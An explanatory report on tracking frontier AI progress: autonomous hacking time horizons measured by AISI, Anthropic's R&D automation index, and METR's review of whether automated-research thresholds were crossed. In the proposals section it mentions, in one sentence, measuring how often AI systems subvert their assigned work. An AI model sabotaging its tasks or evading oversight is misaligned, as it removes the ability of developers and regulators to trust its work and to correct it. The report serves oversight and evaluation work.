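The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks AI hacking ability with an 80% time horizon, like the one METR uses for software work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends.

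By a rough calculation, progress was much faster than either trend implied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks at this level of reliability. Getting from there to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which would have taken more than three years at the first rate and almost two at the second. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI had warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

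Leaving out any one model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The new results are harder to interpret because they rest on only six long tasks, and experts have timed only a little over a third of the whole set. The times for the rest are estimates. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI doesn't know whether the two models' results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

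AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks that have no active defenders. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one with 32 steps, two years after the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A model can therefore cross a threshold if its developer keeps training it after testing, even without a new release.

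AISI says its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The trends still gave governments reason to expect large changes within months, and those changes happened.

Hacking is unusually well suited to a series of increasingly difficult tests. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, and the tasks range from a few minutes of expert work to several days. A practice attack is also very similar to a real one, so a good score is fairly direct evidence of the dangerous ability, though it leaves open how models do against active defenders. AGI has no test like this. The features that make hacking easy to test also make it easy to train, which probably helps explain why the lead time was so short.

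### Claude leads 26% of the work

Automated AI research is the closest to AGI of the abilities that companies watch, because AI that could do the research might then develop whatever abilities it still lacked. Public benchmarks don't show how close AI is to doing this. On one benchmark, where models have to reproduce a published paper's results from its data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic adds that such tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

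Anthropic has published an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages.

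Research had not sped up to match. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but that figure doesn't establish a doubling either.

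Benson-Tilsen's point about bottlenecks explains how both can be true. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If instead the 26% went five times as fast, another 64% went 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% didn't change, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. These speeds are invented, and the calculation may overstate the speed-up, because the index may include work that nobody would have bothered with before AI made it easy.

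The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, the time people needed to review it became the bottleneck.

### Twelve times, eight times or twice

Depending on the measure, AI seems to have changed Anthropic's research a great deal or only moderately.

| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude leads | 26%, up from under 1% | Anthropic's own index |
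| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Anthropic's own count |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | Informal polls and interviews with staff |
| Pace of improvement in models | about 2 times | METR's estimate from Anthropic's data |

The first three describe inputs to research, and only the last describes results. Tom's Hardware notes Anthropic's admission that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since more code isn't necessarily more progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thinks the figure is informative. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, applies several standard economic models, and finds in all of them that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

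The 12-fold figure comes from The Indian Express, which says it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure could be consistent with a doubling of progress, because the work as a whole would go twice as fast if about 55% of it sped up 12-fold and the rest stayed at its old pace. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, so the figure may be wrong.

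Anthropic has also tested models' research judgement, using 129 moments it picked because the human researcher's choice left room for improvement. Models chose a better next step 64% of the time. This shows that they can catch some mistakes, but comparing their judgement with a researcher's would require a sample that also includes moments when the researcher chose well.

### A level that models may have passed in July

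Anthropic's rules include an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In February the company had trouble applying its tests because models scored near the maximum on most of them. According to METR, the company's judgement then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was small, and METR objected to how it framed its questions. The report's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

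In August the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report differed in emphasis. Brinsa writes that in the private version Anthropic put the speed-up just below 2 and considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company had exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

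On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it almost four months late. The threshold is supposed to come well before full automation, so a late warning may still leave time to act, but nobody knows how much.

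A doubling is hard to confirm because the measurements are rough. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate extends both below and above the threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

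Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on whether it counts the whole speedup or only the part due to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, and the threshold would be crossed only if the whole speedup counts. Cotra, who works at METR, reads Anthropic's policy as meaning that its models have already crossed the threshold.

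People outside Anthropic see even less. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so an outside forecaster using public benchmarks would have missed the best evidence. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He also promises a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

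The companies grade their own tests, and a result above a threshold can be expensive for them. OpenAI still declared Astra Critical and held back part of its work, which is evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad result. But hacking tests produce a working attack, which is much harder to dispute than an estimate of 1.97.

### Proposals for better indicators

One response is to collect better data on how AI research is done. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes on capital instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. If a laboratory spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on researchers, its capital share is 90%. This figure comes from accounts, which are harder to misjudge than one's own productivity. It should rise if AI begins to replace researchers, but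 it would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it needs to be read alongside the figures on researchers' time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measurements: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's view that other developers could reproduce its index and outside parties could validate it. Results from other developers would help, because two readings from one company are a poor basis for a forecast. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be about 51% in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve through those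 two readings, it will be about 92%.

Perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposes, uses the same scale from one generation of models to the next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared as the figure fell below 0.8. He also says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at that level. Zvi adds that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Regulators could use perplexity to notice that a model is well beyond anything tested before, but not to work out what to test for.

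Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries are meant to supply that missing knowledge. They are chosen from experts' map of which advances depend on which. Suppose experts think that managing a project, teaching a pupil for a year and running a laboratory all require long-term memory, but that only running a laboratory requires recognising images. Long-term memory is then the better canary, because three arrows lead from it on the map and only one leads from image recognition. Progress on long-term memory would be a reason to start testing for all three abilities.

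This is the only proposal that deals directly with the lack of a theory of intelligence, because the map is a rough theory built from many experts' opinions. Those opinions may be wrong, as expert opinions were about chess and the Winograd schemas, but the map can be tested. If an AI manages long projects well while its long-term memory is still poor, the arrow from long-term memory to managing long projects was wrong, and forecasters should trust the experts' other arrows less.
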